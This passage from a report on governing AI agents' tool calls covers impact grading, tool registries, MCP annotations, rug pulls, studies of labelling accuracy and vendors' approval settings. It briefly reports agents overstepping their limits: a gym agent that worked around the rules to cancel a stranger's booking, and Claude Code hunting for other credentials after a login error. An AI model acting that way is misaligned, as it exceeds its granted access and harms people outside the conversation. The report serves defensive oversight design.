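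The cancellation was serious because it took something from a person who had no part in the conversation. A grade based on scale, money and data sensitivity would have been low, since the call changed one record, cost no money and revealed little. The same call on Andrew's own reservation would have been trivial, so here too the grade depends on the call's arguments.

The case also shows that whether an action can be undone depends on who is trying to undo it. Anyone could cancel a reservation through the gym's software, but the agent could not restore one, so the existence of a booking tool is not enough to make cancellations reversible. The gym's staff presumably could restore a reservation if they knew it had been cancelled. An organisation that marks a tool as reversible should therefore establish who can reverse its effects and whether they would find out in time.

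Similarly, if a customer badly wanted the last coat in stock, the support agent might be overeager and use its tool for cancelling orders to cancel someone else's order. Grading would help only with calls that pass through the enforcement point, and the gym's agent had looked for a way around the normal rules.

### The retailer's grades

The retailer uses three grades, and each call gets the highest grade it reaches on any dimension. A wrong low-impact call costs little or is easy to correct. A wrong medium-impact call does real but limited harm to one customer or the retailer. A wrong high-impact call could lose a large sum, permanently destroy data, or expose or harm people outside the conversation. The refund thresholds apply to the customer's total refunds over the past 30 days, including the one the agent is requesting. As before, the volumes are invented.

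| Tool | Call | Grade | Main reason | Calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_orders | Orders of the customer who wrote | Low | Reveals little | 520 |
| read_customer_record | Record of the customer who wrote | Medium | Reveals an address if the writer is an impostor | 330 |
| search_orders, read_customer_record | Any other customer's data | High | Exposes an outsider | 0 |
| fetch_web_page | A courier's tracking page | Low | Reaches only a known company | 122 |
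| fetch_web_page | Any other page | High | Could carry data to an attacker | 0 |
| export_customer_list | Any | High | Exposes many people | 4 |
| draft_reply | Any | Low | Staff can discard it | 40 |
| send_email | Reply to the customer who wrote, no attachment | Medium | The retailer can't recall it | 60 |
| send_email | Any other recipient, or an attachment | High | Could leak data or harm an outsider | 24 |
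| issue_refund | Total up to $25 | Low | Small sum | 20 |
| issue_refund | Total above $25 and up to $100 | Medium | Moderate sum | 28 |
| issue_refund | Total above $100 | High | Large sum, hard to recover | 46 |
| delete_customer_record | Any | High | Permanent loss | 6 |

The retailer adds a daily limit to catch many small refunds to different people. Once the day's refunds pass $20,000, every further refund counts as high-impact, whatever its size.

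On an ordinary day, 702 calls are low-impact, 418 are medium and 80 are high. Five of the eight tools appear at more than one grade, so a single label per tool would misgrade some of their calls. Two rows have no calls on an ordinary day, but they matter because a hijacked agent would be likely to make those calls.

The retailer can also lower a grade by changing the tool. If delete_customer_record kept each record recoverable for 30 days, and staff checked the deletions within that time, the impact of a wrong deletion would drop from high to medium. The retailer has to set a refund threshold, such as $100, by comparing the cost of wrong refunds with the cost of having someone review refunds, because the threshold has no similar technical basis.

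## What does a registry record about each tool, and who vouches for it?

The enforcement point can apply these grades only if someone has recorded them in the registry. Registry entries have no standard format. AWS suggests recording a tool's name, approved version, required permissions, data classification, review date and expiry date. *Tool Integration*, the manual for the agent platform of the German IT company T-Systems, requires fields including a name, a description, a server address, a risk level and a category such as "financial" or "destructive". AWS's list omits how much harm a tool can do, and T-Systems' omits the tool's owner, version and review date. Both omit how to undo a call.

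### An entry for issue_refund

The retailer combines the two lists and adds an undo path. Its entry for issue_refund, which the payments company's server offers, looks like this (the details are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | issue_refund, at the payments company's server address |
| Owner | Head of payments |
| Version | 2.3, with a fingerprint of the definition the reviewer approved |
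| Input schema | Order number: text. Amount: US dollars, above 0 and at most 5,000. Reason: lost, damaged, returned or other. Request number: text, which the application supplies |
| Credentials | A key that can only issue refunds and look up their status |
| Read/write class | Write |
| Impact level | Depends on the customer's refunds over 30 days, including this one. Low up to $25, medium up to $100, high above that. High for every refund once the day's total passes $20,000 |
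| Data touched | Order number, amount, last four digits of the card |
| Undo path | None for the agent. Finance staff can ask the customer to return the money. After a lost connection, look up the status by request number before retrying |
| Gate | High: hold for a supervisor. Low and medium: run at once |
| Last review | 2 November 2026, valid until 2 May 2027 |

A registry needs to record the server's address with each tool's name because Model Context Protocol expects tool names to be unique only within one server. Two servers may each offer a tool called "search", and even the names that servers give themselves can clash. If the registry matched on names alone, an attacker could publish a malicious tool called issue_refund, and the registry would treat it as approved because the real issue_refund was.

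The owner is responsible for the tool's entry and is notified when the tool fails. Someone outside the owner's team should do the security review, because that team usually wants the tool to stay in service.

An input schema formally describes the arguments a tool accepts, so ordinary code can check a call against it. The $5,000 maximum makes a $50,000 refund fail even if a supervisor would have approved it by mistake. T-Systems recommends a schema but does not require one. The retailer needs one because its impact rule depends on "amount" being a number of dollars.

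For credentials, the retailer can copy T-Systems, whose gateway keeps keys in a vault and adds them when it forwards a call, so the agent never has them. If the agent searched for other credentials after a login error, as Claude Code once did, it would not find these keys among its own files.

T-Systems instead stores the gate in the grant, the record that a particular agent may use a particular tool, together with hourly limits and permitted hours. The retailer could then require approval for refunds by its support agent but let a separate, better-tested finance agent issue them without approval. But someone can grant a dangerous tool and forget to require approval, so T-Systems' security page lists high-risk grants that don't require it for administrators to find.

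A complete entry can still be wrong. One of the ten sample tools in T-Systems' manual is a web scraper graded "low", although the manual reserves that grade for tools with no external communication. This is the same mistake as treating fetch_web_page as an ordinary read.

### Registration as a condition of use

AWS's Agentic AI Lens is a collection of guidance for organisations that build agents. One part of it, AWS's *Tool integration and management practices*, describes five levels of maturity:

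1. There is no shared registry, and each team connects its agents to tools in its own way.
2. A registry lists each tool with its owner and version, but enforcement may be informal. A wiki page would qualify.
3. Agents find tools through the registry or an equivalent gateway, and central software enforces who may call what.
4. Registration is "a gate on production use", so a tool without an entry cannot go live.
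5. The rules themselves are code, and a new tool must pass registry, protocol, policy and monitoring checks before any agent can call it.

At level 3 the registry is the normal route to a tool, and at level 4 it is the only one. This difference matters most for tools a team adds in a hurry, which are the least likely to have had a review. The levels are AWS's judgement of good practice, and several name AWS products. AWS offers no data on how many organisations reach each level or whether those at higher levels have fewer incidents.

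AWS thinks most organisations need documentation standards more than registry software. It advises them to register a tool only if its documentation includes a statement of purpose, schemas, error codes, rate limits and authentication requirements. Rejecting an undocumented tool takes less work than debugging its misuse later.

On T-Systems' platform, registering a tool doesn't give any agent access to it. Each agent also needs a grant. On every call, the gateway checks in turn whether the agent has a grant for the tool, whether the grant covers this kind of use, whether the agent has exceeded its hourly limit, whether the call falls within permitted hours, and whether it needs approval. The gateway logs every decision. The platform can also grant a tool to all agents with a certain tag, using default permissions, which is convenient for a knowledge-base search but would be careless for a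 tool that issues refunds.

Six national cyber agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, gave similar advice in joint guidance in May 2026. They recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, regularly verifying that those are secure, and keeping a trusted registry of third-party components. They also warn against checking permissions only when a system starts. In one scenario, a company gives its customer-support agent a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on permissions it obtained at start-up. The attacker eventually reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

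The agencies want third-party components to be up to date as well as approved, and these aims can conflict. A security patch creates a version that nobody has reviewed, so an organisation that strictly enforces its approved list will keep running the vulnerable version until someone reviews the new one. The retailer needs a faster review for patches than for new features.

### Why a changed tool needs a new review

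Suppose the payments company adds an optional argument to issue_refund, "refund_to", which sends the money to an account other than the card that paid. The tool keeps its name and purpose, but the reviewer's grade, which was right before the change, is now wrong. The retailer's rule grades refunds by amount, so a $20 refund to a stranger's account would count as low-impact and run at once.

MCP permits such changes, since a server's list of tools may change over time. A server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed hosts, but the standard does not require this. Tool definitions in MCP also have no version number. The retailer can make up for this with a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the definition's text and that changes if any character does. The enforcement point compares the current fingerprint with the approved one and refuses the call if they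 differ. The reviewer should fetch the definition with the agent's own credentials, because MCP lets a server offer different tools to callers with different permissions.

Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a tool passes review and its author then swaps in a malicious version. Sharif's Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, has sections on detecting rug pulls and on signing and pinning tool definitions. Pinning means accepting only the approved definition.

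A fingerprint of the definition does not cover the code behind it. The payments company could change what issue_refund does without changing its description. T-Systems deals with this by checking a digital signature on the deployed tool before each call, and its gateway blocks the call and raises an alert if the check fails. But the deployment pipeline signs each tool automatically, so the signature shows that nobody has tampered with the tool since deployment, not that anyone reviewed it. A new version that a developer wrote hastily would still pass. For this reason, AWS lists failing to pin versions as a common mistake.

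Neither check helps much with a server that another company runs, because the retailer never has the code. For these remote servers, AWS recommends limiting network connections and reviewing more strictly how they authenticate callers and handle data. The retailer could also require the payments company, by contract, to announce changes in advance.

Even a change in a description's wording is worth reviewing, because the model chooses tools partly by their descriptions. The six agencies warn, without giving figures, that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and they recommend a consistent format without persuasive language. For a refund tool, "Pays money back to the card used for an order" would be acceptable, but "The fastest way to make any customer happy" might lead the agent to issue refunds when an apology would have been enough. The retailer's application passes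 the descriptions to the model, so the application can replace the server's wording with its own approved wording.

Expiry dates catch unannounced changes by forcing a review. AWS advises organisations to withdraw tools automatically once their review date passes. For the retailer, one forgotten renewal would stop all 94 of the day's refunds, so the owner needs a warning well before 2 May. AWS also recommends keeping old and new versions available during a transition, so that agents that depend on the old version don't break.

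### The labels that come with a tool

Since March 2025, MCP has let a tool's author attach four true-or-false annotations about the tool's behaviour, which give a reviewer a starting point. The protocol's maintainers give an example of how a client, the host's side of the connection, could use each one.

| Annotation | Question it answers | Default | What a client can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | False | If true, skip the confirmation prompt |
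| destructiveHint | If it changes things, can it destroy as well as add? | True | If true, show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | False | If true, retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside entities? | True | If true, check the output for untrusted content |

Annotations are optional. By default, a host should treat a tool without them as one that writes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Model Context Protocol's maintainers say hosts vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

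The fourth annotation fixes one weakness of the read/write label. Both search_orders and fetch_web_page are read-only, but only fetch_web_page is open-world, so a host that reads both hints can treat the two tools differently. Depending on where the server runs, "outside" could mean anything beyond the company's network or anything beyond one laptop.

The hints are less useful for judging impact. The maintainers advise authors to set destructiveHint to false for additive operations. A refund adds a payment and deletes nothing, so the payments company could honestly mark issue_refund as non-destructive, and the same goes for send_email. A host that warned users only about destructive tools would let a $5,000 refund through without a warning. export_customer_list really is read-only, so a host could also skip the confirmation prompt for it.

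MCP's maintainers report that annotations are most often used to decide when to ask for confirmation. As of March 2026, no MCP client showed the annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The maintainers also say that developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while large organisations want more annotations.

### Whether to believe a hint

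A malicious server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem while reviewing the original proposal. He thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what they could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

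As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint, requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide which servers to trust. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, the documentation for one official software kit, is closer to Hosmer's view and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on an untrusted server's annotations.

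Hosmer's position loses little useful information from the four behavioural hints. The defaults already assume a tool is dangerous, so an untrusted author's "dangerous" label helps only with hosts that don't follow those defaults, and a "safe" label can't be relied on. Trusting the title is less risky, since the worst result is usually a misleading name on the screen.

The maintainers distinguish a hint from a contract. A hint informs a decision and should still be useful if some authors get it wrong. A contract is a guarantee that software enforces. If safety depends on a label being true, the guarantee has to come from permissions, network controls or a sandbox. For example, readOnlyHint on search_orders is a hint that the tool changes nothing, while a read-only token for the order system guarantees it.

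An organisation that runs its own servers has more reason to trust their labels than the user of a public server, who may have only a stranger's word for them. The retailer's own staff labelled search_orders, and they can read the code, test it, control when it changes and correct a wrong label the same day. The maintainers therefore think that annotations from a company's internal servers can drive policy, while those from a random server on the internet are "informational at best". They report that in practice most clients treat installation as the sign of trust, so a user who installs a stranger's server has in effect accepted its labels too.

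The payments company falls between these cases. The retailer knows who runs the server and could sue over a false label, but it can't inspect the code. The registry lets the retailer rely on its own reviewer's judgement instead of the company's. If the company marks issue_refund as idempotent, the reviewer can send the same test request twice and check that only one payment arrives. The enforcement point then handles calls using the registry's label rather than the company's annotation.

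### Proposals for more labels

In March 2026 the maintainers counted five open proposals for new annotations or related features. The most developed came from GitHub and OpenAI, which had found gaps in the existing hints while running MCP in production. According to a note attached to Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, that proposal would let servers mark the data in a tool's results as sensitive, private or from an outside source, and the marks would persist as the agent kept working. A host could then detect that an email was about to send private data to an outsider. Another proposal would add a broad set of labels for governance and user interfaces. The other three would each add one hint: unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint.

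SEP-1862 addresses the problem that one annotation has to cover every call to a tool. Before running a call, the host would send the server the exact arguments and get back labels for that call alone. The payments server could return different labels for a $5 refund and a $5,000 one. The host would still have to trust the server's labels.

An interest group formed to consider these ideas together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists eight members, including facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI. The group's initial agenda had four draft proposals, including the two on trust and governance but none of the three single-hint proposals. The group can only make recommendations, and the charter did not yet include a meeting schedule.

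None of the proposals reached the next version of the standard. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no new tool annotations in the July release. The roadmap that Model Context Protocol (2026) published in August also leaves tool annotations out of its five priority areas. It mentions "primitive annotations", but those concern the intended audience and priority of a piece of content, and the maintainers are considering dropping them. Proposals outside the priority areas wait longer and are held to a higher standard. They also need a sponsor, and Model Context Protocol's guidelines expect an interest group to start a separate working group for that purpose.

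The earliest release that could include a new annotation is now due on 30 March 2027. Under the schedule in Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), proposals for that release must be final by mid-January. A proposal that misses the deadline must wait for a later release, and the next one is due in September 2027.

An organisation that runs both the server and the host can add its own labels. MCP tools have a "_meta" field for private metadata, which the retailer could use to attach an impact level to search_orders, but off-the-shelf hosts would ignore a key they did not recognise. The retailer can't edit the payments company's server, so it has to keep the impact level of issue_refund in its own registry.

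## How accurate are the labels?

A reviewer who adds a tool to the retailer's registry usually starts from the annotations and description that came with it, or from a label that a language model suggests. Researchers tested all three in 2026. Many tools have no annotations, about a tenth have a description that doesn't match their code, and models make too many labelling mistakes for an organisation to rely on them alone.

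### How many tools have annotations

Studies of MCP servers often use popular or hand-picked ones, which tend to be in better shape than the rest. To avoid this, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) used 400 servers drawn at random from the official MCP registry, which is a public directory rather than one organisation's list of approved tools. The sample included only servers that people install from the npm software collection and run on their own machines. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairing it or supplying a password, and 195 ran. Of the 2,766 tools they offered, 58.8% had no annotations.

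Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had no annotations. The 58.8% figure therefore depends on the habits of 194 servers' developers, and a single server with 300 tools makes up more than a tenth of the sample. A reviewer can usually tell whether a server has annotations by checking one tool.

In an earlier hand-picked sample, Afsar found that only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations. Developers of well-known servers have more reason to add them. Anthropic, for example, requires annotations for every tool in its connector directory, along with a description that matches what the tool does. But the directory doesn't accept connectors that transfer money, so the retailer couldn't rely on Anthropic's review for a tool like issue_refund.

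In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov requested tool lists from all 9,234 servers in the official registry that were remote, meaning they run on their publishers' machines. About half returned at least one tool, giving 98,291 tools in all. Of these, 26.0% had no annotations, less than half of Afsar's figure.

Much of the difference comes from one publisher, which runs 1,274 of the servers and supplies 45.0% of the tools. All its tools have all four annotations set. Without that publisher, the share of tools with no annotations rises to 47.2%. The remaining gap may reflect a difference between local and remote servers. Neither study could measure servers that failed to respond.

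| Share of tools in the census | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| destructiveHint set on a read-only tool, where it has no meaning | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| destructiveHint set to a value that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Counting annotations can also mislead. Across the whole census, 65.8% of tools had a value for destructiveHint, but the hint applies only to tools that change things. Most of the tools that set it were marked read-only, so the value gave a host no new information. Only 12.9% of tools had a value that applied, and 3.1%, about 3,000 tools, were marked as destructive. The dominant publisher barely affects these last two figures.

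Trofimov and Novikov recorded what servers declared and never called a tool or read its code, so the 3.1% is not an estimate of how many tools are destructive.

### How often the annotations are wrong

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the code in a sample of 1,000 repositories from the official registry, made up of the 200 most popular and 800 drawn at random from the rest. They counted a tool as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. An estimated 70% of destructive tools had neither a destructive annotation nor a server-side confirmation step, and another 20% had the annotation but no confirmation step. These estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the 70% figure is 43% to 88%.

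A missing annotation does little damage if the host follows MCP's cautious defaults and treats the tool as dangerous. Labeling a destructive tool as read-only or non-destructive is worse. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if hosts asked for approval of every tool except those with these labels. Of the destructive tools that their keyword search flagged, 5.4% would run without approval. Including the destructive tools that the search missed raises this to at least 10.6%.

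Some of those annotations may have been made in good faith, since a payment is non-destructive under MCP's definition but destructive under the one Yao and colleagues use. The host would skip the approval whether or not they were.

The same cautious policy would also require human approval for roughly 82% of the harmless tools in the sample. That figure overstates the rate for ordinary harmless tools, because the sample included only those that the search had flagged as suspicious.

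### When the description doesn't match the code

A reviewer who distrusts the annotations can read the tool's description instead, but the description may not match the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Of the 17,030 tools whose description and code could be compared, 1,907 had a mismatch, which is 11.20% of those tools and 9.93% of all the tools. Another 11.3% of all the tools had no description. At least one mismatch appeared on 35% of the servers.

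Their detector collects a tool's code, including the functions it calls, and gives the code and the tool's description to a language model. One prompt asks whether the two are consistent, and another asks whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt decides. On 400 real tools that people had checked, the "consistent" prompt alone found only 47% of the mismatches. The "inconsistent" prompt alone found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were false.

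With all three prompts, the detector found 97% of the mismatches in that sample, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The 97% is too high for the full collection, because half of the 400 sampled tools were ones the detector had already called inconsistent. Among the 200 it had called consistent, people found five mismatches. If the same 2.5% rate holds for the other tools it called consistent, the detector missed nearly 400 mismatches, and the true mismatch rate among the tools it checked is about 13%. Five cases are few to base that correction on, but the 11.20% figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

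The comparison with older methods has a similar problem, because the 197 confirmed mismatches came from the results of Shi and colleagues' new detector, which gave it a large advantage. The new detector caught 192 of them. An earlier detector, from *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), caught 90 when Shi and colleagues rebuilt it.

Many mismatches would waste time rather than cause harm. The most common kind, 35.4% of mismatches, was a description that promised more than the code could do. About a quarter were undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere. These affected nearly 3% of the tools checked. One tool claimed to convert PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service, so a reviewer relying on the description would have classified it as a local read.

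A tool description can also be dangerous if it lists a safeguard that the tool lacks. According to its description, one exchange-trading tool required the user's explicit approval for every order, but its code submitted orders directly. A reviewer reading this description might have decided that the tool didn't need another gate.

About 8% of the servers account for 60% of the mismatches, so if the retailer's reviewer finds one false description, the server's other tools are worth checking closely too.

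### Can a model do the labelling?

A large organisation may have hundreds of tools to label and may want a model to do the work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach using 120 tools chosen from a set of 538 real MCP tools. Three people independently labelled each tool for the actions it could take (such as reading, deleting, sending or spending), the sensitivity of its data, and whether it affected anyone besides the user.

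Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The model gave exactly the same set of action labels as the people for 69.0% of those tools, and the same main action for 90.0%. It matched them on data sensitivity for 77.8% and on outside effects for 86.9%.

The gap between 69.0% and 90.0% can affect which approval rules apply to a tool. Suppose a tool deletes a customer's record and emails the customer a confirmation. A model that labels it only "delete" has the main action right, but a rule that holds all outgoing messages would not apply to the tool.

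Yan also compared the model with simpler methods on all 120 tools. The model's score for full sets is slightly higher here because the comparison includes the 20 tools used to refine its instructions.

| Method | Full set of actions correct | Main action correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Access scope (read, write or admin) | 16.7% | 75.8% |
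| Copying the labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

Access scopes do badly on full sets because a refund, an email and a deletion all count as "write". Keywords fail when a tool's name doesn't reveal what it does, as Yao and colleagues also found. In 40 repositories they checked closely, their search picked up 188 destructive tools, but its rules, which relied heavily on words like "delete" and "send", flagged only 54 of them as possibly destructive.

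Yan then simulated the effect of the model's errors on a "never" rule, which refuses every tool in a category such as deletion. The rule failed to stop 14% of the tools in the blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending tools to a person when the model was unsure of their labels cut the share of tools in the blocked category that could run without review only from 14% to 11%, and raised the share of other tools that were stopped or sent for review from 4% to 7%.

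The remedy did so little because the model was usually confident when it was wrong. Only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. Repeating the labelling might expose more doubtful cases. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels between runs, while ten clear tools got the same labels every time. An organisation could send tools whose labels changed to a reviewer, though Yan did not test how many errors that would catch.

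The test set was deliberately hard, with many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate should be lower on a typical registry. But the people who labelled the tools used only their names, descriptions and input schemas, not their code, so a model misled by a false description could be scored as correct. Yan did not test descriptions written to deceive the model, and concludes that the labeller is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

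### Using several models

Another way to find doubtful labels is to have several models label the same tools and people review the disagreements. Li and colleagues did this to assign their five risk levels to 6,108 tools. Three models labelled each tool from its name and description. If all three agreed, the researchers kept the label. If the labels differed by one level, they used the middle of the three, and if the labels differed by two or more, they reviewed the tool themselves.

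People had to review 777 tools, or 12.7%. The models agreed much more often when the tools were well described. All three gave the same level for 84.4% of tools in the collection with standardised descriptions, compared with 45.7% in the collection with vaguer ones.

Agreement between models was a weak guide to accuracy. A researcher who had not seen the final labels graded 150 randomly chosen tools and gave the same level for 60.0%. For 22.7%, the researcher's grade differed by two levels or more. That is more than the share of tools the team had reviewed, so the models had probably agreed, or nearly agreed, on many of these. Most of the large differences involved tools with poorly specified access to personal, financial or health data, which the researcher graded more severely. This was only one person's judgement, but it suggests that models can underrate the same risks, which comparing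 their labels would not reveal.

Yao and colleagues had better results with a similar method. They used two models from different companies to label each tool, based on its code, by whether it was destructive and what type of confirmation it required. They used a third model to settle disagreements, and people checked the labels for a sample of 60 tools. These reviewers agreed with the type of confirmation for 58 of the 60, and with the destructiveness label for 51 of the 56 tools they were sure of. The other five labels were too cautious, such as "destructive" for a tool that renames a project.

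Two of the differences between the studies probably explain much of the gap. Yao and colleagues let the models read the tools' code and asked them narrower questions than how much harm a tool could do. An organisation that can get a tool's source code should give it to the labelling model. The retailer can do this for search_orders, but not for issue_refund, whose code belongs to the payments company.

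### What labelling errors cost

Suppose a company has a registry of 500 tools, 50 of which can delete data, and wants to block agents from calling those 50. If a model labels the tools with Yan's error rates, the company will miss about seven of the 50 and wrongly block 18 of the other 450. Sending low-confidence labels to a person reduces the misses to five or six, but someone then has to deal with about 32 tools that can't delete data.

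The registry stores each label, so a mislabelled tool gets past the rule every time an agent calls it. A 14% miss rate therefore doesn't mean that the rule stops 86% of deletions, and one mislabelled tool may be enough to empty a database. If the errors are independent, the chance that the model labels all 50 correctly is 0.86^50, or about 1 in 1,900. Even if the company's tools were much easier to label than Yan's and the miss rate was only 1.4%, the chance of at least one miss would still be about 50%.

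The opposite error, labelling a harmless tool as dangerous, mostly wastes time. If the retailer's registry wrongly required approval for search_orders, supervisors would get 520 extra requests a day. At 30 seconds each, that is more than four hours of work, or $130 if a supervisor costs $30 an hour. These costs are invented.

The registry could also wrongly let delete_customer_record run without approval. If the agent deletes six records a day, one deletion in a hundred is wrong, and each wrong one costs $500, the expected loss is $30 a day, which is less than the cost of the needless approvals. But supervisors would complain about 520 needless requests on the first day, and someone would correct that label, whereas nobody would notice the missing approval until a customer's record disappeared. If the missing approval went uncorrected until the next six-monthly review, the expected loss would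 be about $5,400.

When in doubt, it makes sense to choose the stricter label, especially for tools that agents seldom call. If agents call a tool hundreds of times a day, it is worth having a person decide which label is right, because the stricter one could require an approval for every call.

People could also check every tool the model has labelled harmless, since the harmful errors are among those, but in the 500-tool registry that would mean checking nearly 440 tools. It takes less work to give every tool labelled as a read a read-only token, so that a mislabelled tool's first attempt to delete something fails and alerts the reviewer.

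*AgentBound* (2025) describes software that drafts such permissions by writing a manifest of the capabilities an MCP server needs. Developers who reviewed the manifests judged them 80.9% accurate. In a separate comparison with 48 manifests written by people, 28 were identical and 14 differed by one capability. When software enforces the manifest, a missing capability is easier to notice than an unnecessary one, because it stops the tool from working.

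Permissions like these can't reveal every mistake. If the registry wrongly listed export_customer_list as low-impact, the export would still work with a read-only token, without an error message.

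## Which calls should wait for a person?

A label takes effect only once an organisation has decided in advance how to treat the calls that carry it. Most products offer three rules for each class of calls: allow them, ask a person, or never run them. Several vendors start with the simplest policy, which is to allow reads and ask about writes.

### GitLab's rules

GitLab, a platform where companies store and develop software, has a full set of rules for its agents. They appear in *Agent tool governance*, the documentation for a feature still in beta. GitLab sorts tools into three classes, each with a default mode.

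| Class | What its tools do | Default mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Retrieve or display information | Always Allow |
| Write | Create or change something | Always Ask |
| Delete | Delete or irreversibly remove something | Always Ask |

Under Always Allow, the call runs without a prompt. Under Always Ask, the agent pauses until the user approves or rejects the call. Always Deny blocks the tool and hides it from the agent, which gets an error if its plan needs the tool. No class is set to Always Deny by default, so the separate class for deletions has no effect until an administrator uses it, for example to deny every delete tool.

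GitLab organises software projects into groups. A group's owner sets each tool's mode for every project in the group, and a project's maintainer can only make it stricter. If the group's rule is to ask before deleting a branch, a team working on payment code can forbid such deletions, but no team can let them run without approval. The drawback is that a harmless prototype gets the same prompts as the payment code, unless the owner loosens the rule for the whole group.

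GitLab's rules fail closed, meaning that the software refuses calls when it can't check them. If the service that looks up the rules has a persistent error, the agent gets no tools, not even those that only read data. But a tool with no rule at any level defaults to Always Allow. The table of defaults should cover every classified tool, so this probably affects only unclassified ones. Nobody has assessed the risk of those, so an administrator would do well to set a mode for every tool.

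GitLab's defaults would require approval only for writes, so the retailer would get 224 requests a day and no review of customer-list exports. Setting export_customer_list to Always Ask and draft_reply to Always Allow would require approval for exports and cut the requests to 188 a day. It would be hard to get much lower because each mode applies to every call to a tool, whereas a rule based on each call's grade would hold only 80 calls a day.

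### ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot Studio

OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* separates what a connected app can do in ChatGPT from when ChatGPT has to ask. For apps that support it, administrators first choose which read and write actions to enable. They then choose an approval setting:

- "Always ask" covers reads as well as changes.
- "Allow read actions" lets reads run and asks before changes.
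- "Allow low-risk actions" approves low-risk actions automatically. Higher-risk ones may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them.
- "Allow all actions" removes the extra prompts. Administrators can choose it only for some individual apps, not in the standard setting for the whole organisation.

The third option is closer to an impact grade than to a read/write label, but it leaves the grading to ChatGPT. Administrators also choose in advance whether ChatGPT enables all of an app's new actions, only the reads, or none. Enabling only the reads would still automatically let in a new tool for exporting customer data.

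Those approval settings apply to conversations. An organisation's members can also build workspace agents in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, these agents need human approval for write actions by default, but an agent's builder can change this.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, is stricter about writes. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that members must approve a connected app's write tools again in each task, unless the organisation's owner allows them to approve a tool for all tasks. A read tool skips this approval only if its annotations mark it as read-only. Most custom connectors have no annotations, so Cowork requires approval for all their tools, including simple searches. Members can also switch to a mode called "Automatically approve", unless the owner turns this option off.

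In a course for enterprise administrators, Anthropic describes three settings for each write or delete tool: always allow, needs approval, or blocked. It suggests that most organisations start by blocking all of these tools. A group would get write access only after its work shows a need for it and the person responsible for the data risk signs off.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents, has the opposite default. *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents* describes an option, "Ask the end user before running", that is off until the agent's maker turns it on for a tool. Microsoft recommends the option for sensitive or regulated work and for changes made on the user's behalf. But the end user of the retailer's agent is the customer. Asking customers to confirm their own refunds would catch misunderstandings but not fraud, because a fraudster would say yes.

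In September, Microsoft (2026) listed a more general approval gate as in development and due for release that month. Regardless of the agent's instructions, it pauses chosen tools until a person approves the call, approves the tool for the session, or denies the call. The request appears in the channel where the agent is running, so the retailer would have to make sure a supervisor, not the customer, answers it.

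On Microsoft's platform, administrators can also block tools outright. *Connector action control* lets them block individual actions within a connector, the link between an agent and another service. A newer system of policies became generally available in June 2026. It works from a list of permitted actions and MCP servers, according to ERP Today's *Microsoft Power Platform Narrows the Access Gap for ERP Agents*. The software checks the list both when someone builds an agent and when the agent runs, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced by Itelio. But *Control 1.4*, an unofficial guide from the same month, notes that administrators could block an MCP server only as a whole. If the payments company's server offered both refunds and status look-ups, they would have to block both or neither.

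| Product | Default for writes | Who can let writes run without asking |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Ask | The group's owner |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Ask | The agent's author |
| Claude Cowork | Ask in each task | Members, if the organisation's owner permits it |
| Copilot Studio | Run at once | No change needed |

### Official advice

Singapore's regulator, IMDA, recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint in version 1.5 of its framework:

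- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
- atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approving any purchase above a certain price.

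The second kind, taken literally, would cover 184 of the retailer's daily calls, including every routine reply and $5 refund. The third kind can't be identified from a tool's label, because the enforcement point needs data on what is normal for the agent.

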